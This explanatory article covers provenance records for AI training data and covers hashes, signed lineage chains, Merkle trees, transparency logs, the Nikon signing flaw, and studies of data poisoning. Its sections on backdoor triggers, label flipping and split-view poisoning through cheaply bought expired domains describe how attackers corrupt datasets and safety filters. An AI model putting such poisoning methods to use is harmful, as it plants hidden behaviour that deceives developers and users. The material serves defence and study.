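# Tampered Provenance Records and Falsely Sourced Data in AI Training

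## What provenance records say and how training pipelines rely on them

Data provenance is the history of where a piece of data came from, who supplied it, and what has been done to it since. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide for people who secure AI systems, uses IBM's definition of provenance as a historical record built from the metadata that data picks up as it moves from one process to the next. AI developers need such records because they write very little of what they train on. They collect text from the web, download other people's datasets, pay contractors for labels, and generate examples with other models. The total can run to trillions of words, far more than anyone on the project could read, so developers rely partly on provenance records to decide which data to trust.

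A *provenance record* is a statement of where a dataset came from, who supplied it and when. For example, a dataset's page on a hosting site might state that a university group collected its 10,000 questions from a public forum in 2022. The *lineage* is the part of the record that lists the steps by which people copied, filtered, labelled or merged the data, such as "removed duplicates, then translated into English".

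Provenance records can be wrong because of carelessness or because someone wants to get bad data past the developer. *Data poisoning* means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, if a company trains a spam filter on messages labelled by its users, a spammer can poison the data by opening an account and labelling advertisements as ordinary mail. If the spammer also puts the same unusual mark in each of those advertisements, the filter may learn to pass any message with the mark while still catching other spam. This is a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. Here the trigger is the mark. The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, so it is 90% if 90 of 100 marked advertisements get through. A model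 with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger, so developers have a reason to care about where the data came from as well as how the model behaves.

### One document on its way into a training run

The *training pipeline* is the sequence of steps from collecting data through cleaning and labelling it to training the model. It often begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages in bulk. On 4 December 2013, its crawler fetched a page of basketball stories from the website of an Orlando radio station. Along with the page, the crawler stored the address it had requested, the time to the second, the IP address of the server that answered, the length of the reply and a digest of the content. The digest is a *cryptographic hash*, a short value computed from a file. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly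 find a different file with the same hash.

The crawler writes this record automatically and nobody countersigns it. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), the standard for such crawl files, requires an identifier, a length, a date and a record type, but not the digests. A March 2025 comparison of four validation tools, from a Common Crawl repository, shows that all four check the digests and none checks the address. A tool can recompute a digest from the file, but it cannot confirm the page's origin that way, because the origin depends on an exchange between two computers years ago.

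Language models train on plain text, so the next step strips out the page's code. Common Crawl does this too, and its sample record for extracted text lists the address, the date and the length. The extracted text is a different string of bytes, so the original page's hash doesn't match it. Anyone who wants to connect the two must trust the extraction or repeat it. Accidental mistakes at this stage can last for years. According to Common Crawl's list of errors, the title field in its metadata files held the last title on a page instead of the first in crawls from 2013 to 2024.

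Now suppose that a developer downloads the crawl, discards most of it and keeps the basketball page. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) describes a method that could record this filtering row by row. For each operation, the method stores a table of zeros and ones, T, in which T(o, i) = 1 if output record o derives from input record i. If a filter receives three documents and drops the second, then T(1, 1) = 1, T(2, 3) = 1 and every other cell is zero. The second column contains only zeros, which shows that the second document was dropped. A join of two datasets needs a third index, and appending one dataset to another takes two tables, one per source. A developer can follow the tables backwards to trace any row to the file where the pipeline began, but has to accept what that file's label states about its origin.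 The method was built for debugging and tested on three real pipelines and a synthetic benchmark, not on anything close to a web crawl.

Developers usually publish coarser records. The lineage appendix of *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial procurement, reports about 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of filtered web text in a corpus of about 100 billion. The information it lists as unavailable includes the volume before filtering, the cutoff date, the mix of languages, the filtering classifier's thresholds, and the deduplication details. A reader could not tell from this appendix whether the corpus included the basketball page.

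A team may then turn the page into labelled examples, such as questions about a game with their answers. The team that commissions the work keeps the record, which should name the contractor or model that wrote the labels. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers who audit training datasets, found in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) that the most common generator behind synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%. A second person can test the quality of the labels by redoing a sample, but it is harder to test who wrote them.

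The next step is merging datasets, where provenance records become sparse. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the ancestry of 83 widely used datasets for post-training (the stage at which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and to reason). The information was scattered across papers, repository pages and blog posts, with no common format. They used language-model agents to read it, sent doubtful findings to human experts, and identified 430 datasets joined by 971 links. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, had included the same source by more than one route, and 46.48% of its entries were redundant. Another, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, because they were already in upstream data, although its makers had never added the test themselves. A poisoned file can also enter a dataset through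 upstream data without its makers knowing.

The agents reconstructed the graph from what people had written about their datasets. Li and colleagues removed links in which the supposed source was newer than the dataset derived from it. That check would catch a careless forgery, but a false account with plausible dates and a well-written page would probably have entered the graph.

Finally, the team freezes the merged set under a version number and, if it is careful, hashes and signs it. A *digital signature* is a value showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file or statement. If a university signs its release, anyone can confirm that those files were signed with the university's key. An *attestation* is a signed statement about how a file came to be, such as a server's statement that it made file B by running version 3 of a filter on file A. *Audit Trails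 for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the record at this point should cover the sources, collection method, licences, filtering policy, dataset versions that enter training, and any waivers granted for particular sources.

That is a proposal, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer follows it. Developers often conceal their training data for business reasons, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes. Disclosure has declined even among openly downloadable models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

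### Four things a record may or may not secure

It is easy to speak of a "verified" dataset as if verification were one thing. A developer who relies on a record relies on four separate properties:

1. The bytes are unchanged since someone made the record.
2. The party named as the issuer did issue it.
3. No step is missing.
4. What the record states is true.

To check that a downloaded file is unchanged, a developer recomputes its hash and compares it with the value in the provenance record. If the two match, the file is, for practical purposes, identical to the one the record describes. This works only if the recorded hash is genuine, and an intruder who can replace a file can often replace the hash published with it. A digital signature on the record helps the developer check who issued it. Strictly, a valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key approved the statement,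 and attackers sometimes steal keys.

Cryptography only partly solves the problem of missing steps. If every entry in a lineage includes the hash of the previous entry, removing one from the middle breaks the chain. A transparency log, which is a public list where anyone can notice if an old entry is removed or changed, makes it harder to rewrite the history later. Both methods protect only recorded entries, so if an engineer runs a script without logging it, the chain stays intact even though a step is missing.

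Hashes and signatures cannot show that a provenance record is true, and better algorithms will not change that. A hash function takes a string of bytes, and a signing algorithm takes a string and a key, but neither takes as input the events that the string describes. For example, a supplier could generate 50,000 customer reviews with a language model, write a record stating that they come from a shop's archive, hash the files and sign everything with its own key. Every check would succeed even though the reviews are fake. The signature would still have some value, because the developer would know whom to hold responsible and would have a statement that the supplier could not alter unnoticed.

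Having the shop's own server sign the export would stop this supplier but not the shop itself, whose server can sign fake reviews as easily as real ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manifest that binds a model to declared sources, preprocessing and licences. The paper acknowledges a similar limit in trusted hardware (chips that attest which code ran), which cannot by itself resolve a dispute over which data a developer used.

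Somebody has to check the source to find out whether a provenance record is true. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) checked licences in this way for *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text. They were concerned about "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. They excluded entire sources whose labels they did not trust, and they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material. They also searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks and then manually inspected the 1,000 largest domains, because a mark on a page may apply only to a single photograph. Kandpal and colleagues still warn that some laundered text may have got in. They were looking mainly for careless labels, and a channel deliberately built to look legitimate would have been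 harder to catch.

### Three forms of attack

An attacker can alter a true record to make poisoned data look trustworthy, for example by deleting the step where an unknown contributor's file came in. Hashes and signatures protect well against this if someone checks them.

The attacker can also change the data without altering the record. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who controls one of those addresses can change what later developers download from it. The record remains literally accurate, but a hash of the original content would expose the change if the record includes one and the developer checks the download against it.

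The attacker can instead enter data with *fabricated lineage*, a record that states a false origin or history from its first entry. The invented shop reviews are an example. No earlier, true version of the record exists for comparison, so the false record passes a hash or signature check just as a true one would. If anything exposes the forgery, it will be that the record looks unusual next to genuine ones.

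### How incomplete honest records are

Records that nobody has tampered with can also look odd. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reports the first large audit by the group of that name, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It compared the licence stated by each dataset's own authors with what three websites displayed.

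| Site | No licence shown | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the manual search, the share with no licence fell to about 30%. The last column includes restricted datasets that a site displayed with no licence at all, which make up 217 of the 505 cases on Hugging Face. Another 122 were restricted datasets that the site showed as free for commercial use. Mahari and colleagues attribute many of the errors to contributors who mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data.

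A licence is only a proxy for provenance, since a dataset can have the right licence and the wrong source. The audit's findings on sources are less exact but about as worrying. Many datasets had lost track of their original sources through repeated repackaging, so volunteers scanned about 500 academic papers to recover them. In 7.0% of cases, they could establish only that the text came from undisclosed web pages.

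The Initiative's 2024 audit covered 3,916 datasets of text, speech and video. Longpre and colleagues found no licence documentation for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. Because they had searched several sites for each dataset, these figures should be compared with the earlier 30%. The lower text figure may reflect real improvement, since the 2023 audit had already found that new datasets came with licences far more often than old ones. Datasets with a permissive or unspecified licence, but with restrictions somewhere in their sources, made up 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours. For text, the restriction was often a clause in the terms of OpenAI or another model provider against building competing models. Lawyers may doubt whether such a clause binds third parties, but the dataset's label still disagrees with the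 terms of its sources, and nobody has reconciled them.

Later studies also found that licence information is often missing or lost. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) found that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences lacked the licence text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications in the same study, so these gaps are not equally common wherever people share files. Of the models trained on datasets whose notices were in order, 27.59% kept the notice. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive licence terms.

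A missing licence is a weak sign of forgery because many honest datasets lack one too. Suppose that one dataset in 1,000 is forged, and that every forgery and 30% of honest datasets lack a licence. A developer who flags every dataset without a licence would then flag about 300 honest datasets for each forged one. A missing licence multiplies the odds of forgery by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the developer checks only a hosting site, where about 70% of datasets show no licence, the multiplier falls to about 1.4, and the sign is nearly worthless. A conflict between a dataset's label and its sources is little better as a sign, because such conflicts are also common in honest data.

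An honest curator who inherits a dataset third-hand may spend days looking for its source and still have to leave that field of the provenance record blank. A forger can fill in every field in a few minutes, which makes the forged record more complete than most honest ones.

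## Altering lineage records, and what hashes, signatures and logs prevent

Computer scientists studied forged file histories before large language models existed. In *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (2009), Hasan, Sion and Winslett asked how an auditor could trust a document's history after it had passed through many people's computers, each fully controlled by its owner. In one of their examples, a doctor misreads a patient's tests and later rewrites the patient's diagnosis in the file. In another, a farmer leaves out the entry showing that a sick cow once lived at his feedlot.

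Their answer is a chain of entries that travels with the document. Each person who changes the document adds an entry with their name, a description of the change, the hash of the document afterwards, and a checksum C. For entry i, the checksum is

C(i) = S(hash of entry i, C(i − 1))

where S stands for signing with that person's secret key. Suppose that Ana collects a dataset, Ben adds a file to it and Carla removes the duplicates. Carla signs a string that contains Ben's checksum, and Ben's checksum covers Ana's. If an attacker deletes Ben's entry, Carla's signature no longer verifies, and the attacker would need Carla's key to repair it. In a plain *hash chain*, which has the same structure without the signatures, anyone with write access could alter an early entry and recompute all the later ones in seconds.

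An auditor who can read the descriptions can also undo the changes one at a time and compare each result with the recorded hash. This would show whether Carla had added rows while claiming only to remove duplicates. For a dataset, this check requires keeping everything that each step removed.

The end of the chain is less secure, because no later signature covers it. Hasan and colleagues describe a document that six people, A to F, have handled. With D's help, F can drop E's entry and present the history as A, B, C, D, F. The researchers concede that technical means alone cannot prevent this. Their scheme slowed typical file workloads by 1% to 13%. The journal version, *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009), reports a slowdown of 12% to 16% if the system also records every time someone reads a file.

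Hasan and colleagues did not try to stop people from discarding an entire history. They reasoned that a cow with no papers is highly suspect, and that many parties would have to collude to invent convincing ones. Neither point carries over well to training data. Legitimate datasets often have no recorded history, and one supplier can write a whole chain alone by inventing several contributors and giving each a signing key.

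### Five ways to falsify a true record

Suppose a university publishes a dataset of forum questions in eight files. The dataset's lineage record lists the source, each file's hash and the preparation steps. An attacker who wants developers to train on a poisoned version has several options.

| What the attacker does | Access needed | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an unsigned field, such as the source of file 3 | Permission to edit the record | Compare the record with an earlier copy, or require a signature over every field |
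| Replaces file 3 and its stored hash together | Write access to both, often through one storage account | Compare the file with a hash from somewhere else, or with one signed by a key kept elsewhere |
| Deletes the step that added an unknown contributor's file | Permission to edit the lineage | Verify the signed chain, and compare its newest entry with an outside copy |
| Restores an old version together with its old record | An old copy, and control over what the site or a mirror serves | Look up the newest version in a transparency log |
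| Signs a false record with a stolen key | The secret key, or control of a machine that signs with it | The key's owner searches a public log for signatures they did not make |

Some widely used formats have unsigned fields. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that writes a standard for signed records about media files. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that SPDX, a common format for listing software components, had no signature in version 2.3. An attacker could therefore change anything in such a file, including the checksums meant to reveal changes to the software.

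Restoring an old version is harder to notice, because every statement in the old record was true when the university signed it. Suppose the university found a poisoned file in release 3 and removed it in release 4. If an attacker makes a mirror site serve release 3 again, the hashes match and the signature is valid. The developer can detect this only by learning from another source that release 4 exists. An expiry date on the signature would limit the damage, but someone would then have to keep re-signing unchanged data.

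An attacker who steals a signing key, perhaps through a leaked credential, can produce signatures that no mathematical test can distinguish from the owner's. The owner can revoke the key by publishing a notice that others should stop accepting it, but they must then decide how to treat everything the owner signed before the theft. An independent log helps because it shows which records existed before the theft. The dates inside the signed records do not help, because the thief can write any date.

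### Hash trees and transparency logs

A developer who needs only file 3 should not have to download all eight files to check it. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, makes this possible. The university hashes each file to get h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

- h12 = hash(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = hash(h12, h34), and likewise h5678
- root = hash(h1234, h5678)

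The root is a single short value that depends on every byte of all eight files. If an attacker replaces file 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root.

To check file 3, the developer needs the file, the root and the three sibling hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The developer hashes the file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, file 3 is the file that the university hashed. Each doubling of the dataset adds one sibling hash, so a dataset of a million files needs 20 and one of a billion needs 30.

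Suppose the attacker controls the university's storage. The attacker replaces file 3, recomputes the four values that depend on it, and saves them over the old ones. A developer who downloads everything from that storage and repeats the calculation gets a match. The three sibling hashes are unchanged because they don't depend on file 3. The root has changed, but the developer has no other root to compare it with. A list of web images and their hashes has the same weakness if the attacker can edit the list.

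The root therefore has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control. A signature on the root is enough if the university keeps its signing key off the storage server. Another option is a transparency log, which also uses a hash tree but allows new entries only at the end. Suppose the log held four entries last month and its operator published the root h1234. It now holds eight entries and has a new root. Anyone who kept last month's root can ask for h5678, compute hash(h1234, h5678), and compare the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. An operator who had deleted entry 2 could not supply a value for h5678 that produced the new root.

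With such a log, a developer can look up the university's latest release, and the university can look for releases it never made, but the log helps only if they check it. A dishonest operator could also show one list to the developer and another to everyone else, which would stay hidden until the developer compared roots with someone else.

### Atlas: recording each step as it happens

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper from researchers at Intel, tries to combine these methods across a whole training pipeline. It considers a company that rents computing from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust. The provider might poison the data while cleaning it, or skip part of the training to save money.

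In Atlas, software attached to the pipeline hashes every dataset and model that goes into or comes out of a step. It also records what happened during the step, including preprocessing operations, training settings and changes in the model's weights. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to isolate a program from the machine's operator. At the end, the software signs the record with a key generated inside that environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the steps form a chain. If the provider swaps the dataset between cleaning and training, the hash of the training input will not match the hash of the cleaning output.

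The records go into a transparency log, which also holds "golden values": hashes of the files and software that the producers regard as good. Before using a file, a verifier checks who signed its record, compares its hash with the golden value, examines the hardware's attestation, and follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system on two fine-tuning jobs, one using BERT, a language model often adapted to tasks such as sorting text, and the other using BGE reranker, a model that orders search results by relevance. The system added less than 8% to training time, and caching cut verification time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary, and they based their security analysis on the design without testing it against attackers. Both jobs were also small compared with training a large language model, which runs on thousands of graphics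 processors. They list weak support for attestation on such chips as an open problem and leave coordinating trusted hardware across many machines for future work.

Atlas moves trust to other parties. The design assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws, that participants manage their keys well, and that those who run the log and verify the records are honest. It excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Atlas also relies on the golden values being taken from sound files. If a producer takes in a poisoned file and nobody examines it, the file's hash becomes the golden value, and Atlas will then reject any correction that lacks a new record.

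### What an attacker can do at each unsigned stage

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) examines what an attacker gains from write access to one unsigned part of a pipeline. Dahme tests this on a small neural network that identifies vehicles from their sound. Software converts about 9,600 recordings made at intersections in Melbourne into spectrograms, which show each recording's frequencies over time, and the network learns from these. About 84% of the recordings are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks.

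Dahme rates how exposed each stage is to two attacks. In label flipping, the attacker changes an example's stated class. In the backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a small patch to the spectrogram as a trigger.

| Unsigned stage | Label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Low | High |
| Annotation files | High | Low |
| List of features and labels | High | High |
| Software that makes the spectrograms | Low | High |
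| Division into training and test sets | High | Medium |
| Saved model | Not applicable | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the experiments cover only a few of the combinations. In the main experiment, Dahme relabelled 48 trucks (0.5% of the dataset) as cars. Averaged over three training runs, the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Relabelling 96 trucks gave a misclassification rate of 94.9%. The backdoor version reached 94.87% whether or not the test recording had the patch, so the trigger added nothing because the flipped labels had already made the model misclassify most trucks.

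Dahme explains the steady accuracy with a bound. If a class makes up a share β of the examples, getting every member of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β, as long as the other classes are unaffected. An attack on trucks can therefore lower overall accuracy by no more than about 3 percentage points, which a developer might attribute to chance. The maximum drop is smaller for rarer classes, so attacks on them are harder to detect from overall accuracy alone.

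The bound is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline number. The 48 relabelled trucks are a tiny part of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. That leaves at most about 80 trucks for testing. The reported accuracy is also odd because it did not change, although losing 95.7% of the trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points if the clean model had recognised nearly all of them. Either the clean model was already poor at recognising trucks or other classes happened to improve. Another row lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. The paper is a preprint by a single author, the chief technology officer of a venture capital firm, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact rates.

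To defend against tampering, Dahme builds a hash tree in which each leaf covers an example's identifier, label, recording and spectrogram. Flipping even one label would change the root, which the training program checks before loading any data, stopping if it has changed. Dahme concludes that such cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence, but the paper's comparison shows that an ordinary table of errors for each class also catches label flipping. The hash tree also would not catch a compromised annotation company, which the paper lists as a possible attacker, because the company would flip the labels before anyone built the tree and the root would be computed from the wrong labels.

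### Official guidance on signing training data

C2PA's guidance mostly covers what to put in a record. A dataset in a single file gets one signed manifest containing the file's hash. A dataset in many files gets a top-level manifest that lists the others as "ingredients". Text and binary datasets have no place to embed a manifest, so it goes in a separate file. The manifest for a fine-tuned model lists both the original model and the fine-tuning data. The guidance also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation portions, since an attacker can do harm by moving examples from one portion to another or even by changing the order of examples during training.

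One of the sample manifests lists SHA-1 as its hash function, perhaps by mistake. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A malicious supplier could use that technique to submit a harmless file for review and later replace it with a poisoned file that has the same hash. SHA-256, which appears in most of the other samples, has no known weakness of this kind.

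Government agencies have focused on who should sign data and when. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *AI Data Security* with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to sign the original version of a dataset and to have whoever makes a later revision sign that revision. It also recommends keeping the history in a signed, append-only database, and storing a cropped or resized image as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The agencies also recommend signatures that would withstand attack by a quantum computer. Dahme uses such signatures too, because an attacker could save today's signed records and forge new ones in the same signer's name once quantum computers can break older signature methods.

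The two documents are reasonably compatible, and NSA recommends content credentials, the kind of signed record that C2PA defines. They differ in when protection begins. A C2PA manifest can come from whoever created the data, whereas NSA's advice to sign a dataset on ingestion protects it only from that moment, so a file poisoned before it arrives would still carry a valid signature. The agencies therefore tell developers to look for malicious material first, "as much as possible", and to consider demanding a formal certificate from the supplier. But the certificate states that the data is free of *known* compromised material, so a supplier who has never looked for any can sign it honestly.

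The NSA document also quotes a warning that credentials alone cannot show whether content is true. C2PA's guidance makes a stronger claim in one place, treating a valid signature traceable to the sensor that captured the data as assurance that the data is not part of an attempt to extract a model's contents.

### A valid signature on a false statement

A sensor's signature can be genuine and still mislead, as an incident with a Nikon camera showed in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that he could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign an image taken with a camera that had no certificate. He later got his Z6 III to sign a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which he had made with an image generator. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s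 C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's email to customers, which confirms a fault in the company's provenance function and invalidates every certificate issued since launch. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports that Nikon confirmed the revocation.

Horshack got a valid signature without stealing a key or altering a signed file, because the camera signed exactly the bytes it was given. The signature falsely implied that the camera had photographed the scene. Checking the signer's honesty would not have helped, because nobody at Nikon meant to deceive anyone.

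Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates, but existing users could go on signing as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud. Nikon also revoked the certificates, but according to PetaPixel, the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default in September 2025. When Horshack turned the check on, his images failed validation. Revocation also invalidated the credentials on genuine photographs, and Nikon told customers that these "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A company that revoked its key for signing datasets would likewise invalidate its signatures on genuine datasets, and developers whose software never checks for revocation would go on accepting the old signatures.

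### When the records are the training data

In some security systems, the provenance record is itself the training data rather than a description of it. An operating system can keep an audit log of which files each program opened, which other programs it started and which servers it contacted. Software turns the log into a provenance graph, with programs, files and network connections as nodes and their interactions as links. A detector learns from a period of normal activity and then raises an alarm when part of the graph looks unusual. An attacker who can influence the log during the training period can poison the detector.

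In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on four detectors, including their own. In one attack, they altered some of the nodes and links in the training graph. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious activity that the detector finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| Share of training graph altered | Threatrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
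|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| 10% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.983 |
| 20% | 0.739 | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.937 |
| 50% | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.522 | 0.899 |

During training, MirGuard makes altered copies of each graph and learns to represent them in nearly the same way as the original. It allows only alterations that could occur on a real computer. For example, a copy can show a program contacting a server but not a file doing so. MirGuard then clusters the representations of normal activity and raises an alarm for anything too far from every cluster.

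MirGuard's advantage is probably smaller in practice than in this table, because its training copies add and remove nodes and links much as the test attack does. Sang and colleagues note that altering a large part of a graph is hard to do unnoticed, which makes the 10% row more relevant than the 50% row. Some of the paper's other numbers cannot be right. For a second attack, which swaps the features of nodes, the paper reports that FLASH has an F1 score of 0.931 with only 79.0% of its alarms correct. Even if FLASH had found all the malicious activity, its score could not have exceeded 0.883.

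Sang and colleagues assume that other systems protect the integrity of the logs. A signed hash chain would expose someone who swapped entries after the computer had written them. But it would not stop an intruder who, while the detector is still learning, runs a malicious program that opens ordinary files and contacts ordinary servers. The computer would log this activity correctly, and the detector would learn to treat the program as normal.

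## Data that changes after its record is written

For many of the largest image datasets, the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses with captions, and developers download the pictures from the websites that host them. A hash or signature on the list covers the addresses and captions but not the pictures.

Maintainers publish links instead of the pictures themselves because of cost and law. The pictures behind LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion entries from the German non-profit LAION, would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy law make it risky to share copies of other people's photographs. LAION's *Questions, answered* tells people who want a picture removed that its datasets hold only links and metadata, and that EU and German law allow any organisation to publish such links for research.

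Suppose a dataset's maintainer lists the address of a photograph on a gardener's website, with the caption "a ripe apple". Two years later the gardener stops paying for the domain name, and a stranger buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. Developers who download the dataset after that receive the stranger's picture with the original caption. This is *split-view poisoning*, in which an attacker gives people who download a dataset different content from what its maintainer saw at the same address.

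### What $60 would have bought

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an outsider could take over. The attacker in their study has little skill or money, has no inside help, and knows only what the maintainer has published. The attacker can change what a small number of web addresses return but cannot edit captions or add entries. The attack works only if developers don't compare what they download with what the maintainer saw.

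This is possible because registrars lease domain names for limited periods, and anyone can take over a name when its holder stops paying. Criminals had already bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks and of sites that served software libraries, and used them to steal data or spread malware.

Carlini and colleagues looked up each domain in the datasets from two separate data centres, first in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it. They left out domains held by speculators, who are slow and expensive to deal with. The table gives their results for six of the datasets, and the figures in the last column are minimums.

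| Dataset | Released | Entries | Images on expired domains | Images that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

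Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new datasets can be exposed too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, during the study, and on that day $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively, by buying domains for $60 a year. The $60 is an estimate from a registrar's prices, since the researchers bought only six domains per dataset. The NSA repeated the estimate in its May 2025 guidance and called the attack a viable threat even from attackers with few resources.

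### Who was still downloading

A new owner of a domain can affect only later downloads, not a copy of the dataset that a developer made in 2021. To find out how many people were still downloading the data, Carlini and colleagues ran a server on the domains they had bought and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. The server answered every request for a picture with "not found", so downloaders skipped the entry as they would for a dead site.

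The server received about 15 million requests a month, including traffic from search crawlers and other visitors, so the researchers used two conditions to decide which internet addresses were downloading a dataset. An address had to request at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the researchers' six domains, including at least one from each domain, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 addresses to 64.

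Over six months of the log, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because a team that spreads a download over several machines fails the first condition, as does anyone who downloads a smaller selection, such as LAION-Aesthetics, instead of the billion-image list it came from. But some of the copies they counted may never have been used to train a model.

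### The search for real attacks

After an attack through an expired domain, the pictures should differ from those at the dataset's release, and the domain should have a new owner. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that showed both signs. They had the original files of Conceptual Captions and found one match among the domains that hosted more than ten of its pictures. A speculator had bought the domain and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. Comparing the files by exact hash turned up two more candidates, but their owners had not changed. Their registrations had lapsed for a while, and the sites had re-encoded their pictures.

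Nobody had kept the original files of LAION-400M, so the researchers compared CLIP embeddings instead. CLIP is a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and its embeddings are lists of numbers that represent what is in an image. By this measure, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

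This is fairly good evidence that nobody had run a large, crude attack on either dataset, but much weaker evidence that nobody had run a careful one. The researchers examined only about one in a thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that held at least one changed picture, and an attacker who altered pictures slightly could have kept the embeddings close to the originals. They did not search the other eight datasets this way.

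### Poisoning a model through its pictures alone

Earlier researchers had poisoned models like CLIP, but they used datasets of 3 million images and captions chosen by the attacker. Someone who buys an expired domain can't change the captions already in the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack could work with those captions by simulating it on their own copy of LAION-400M, without serving altered pictures to anyone.

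For the label "apple", they took 1,000 entries on domains available to buy whose captions contained the word, and replaced all their pictures with a single unrelated one. A model trained on the result should learn to associate that picture with "apple". They did this for ten labels, choosing domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases.

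In a second version, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat ten harmless pictures as obscene. This time they replaced pictures that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. The paper gives the success rate as above 90% in one place and as 90%, or nine of the ten pictures, in another.

In each case the attacker had changed 1,000 of 408 million images, or 0.00025%. Because training such a model is expensive, however, the researchers put all twenty attacks into one training run, which therefore included about 20,000 replaced images. Each attack also affected only the one picture that appeared 1,000 times in every pass through the data. An attacker could use this to get a rival's logo blocked as obscene, but the experiment does not show that they could make a model misidentify apples in general.

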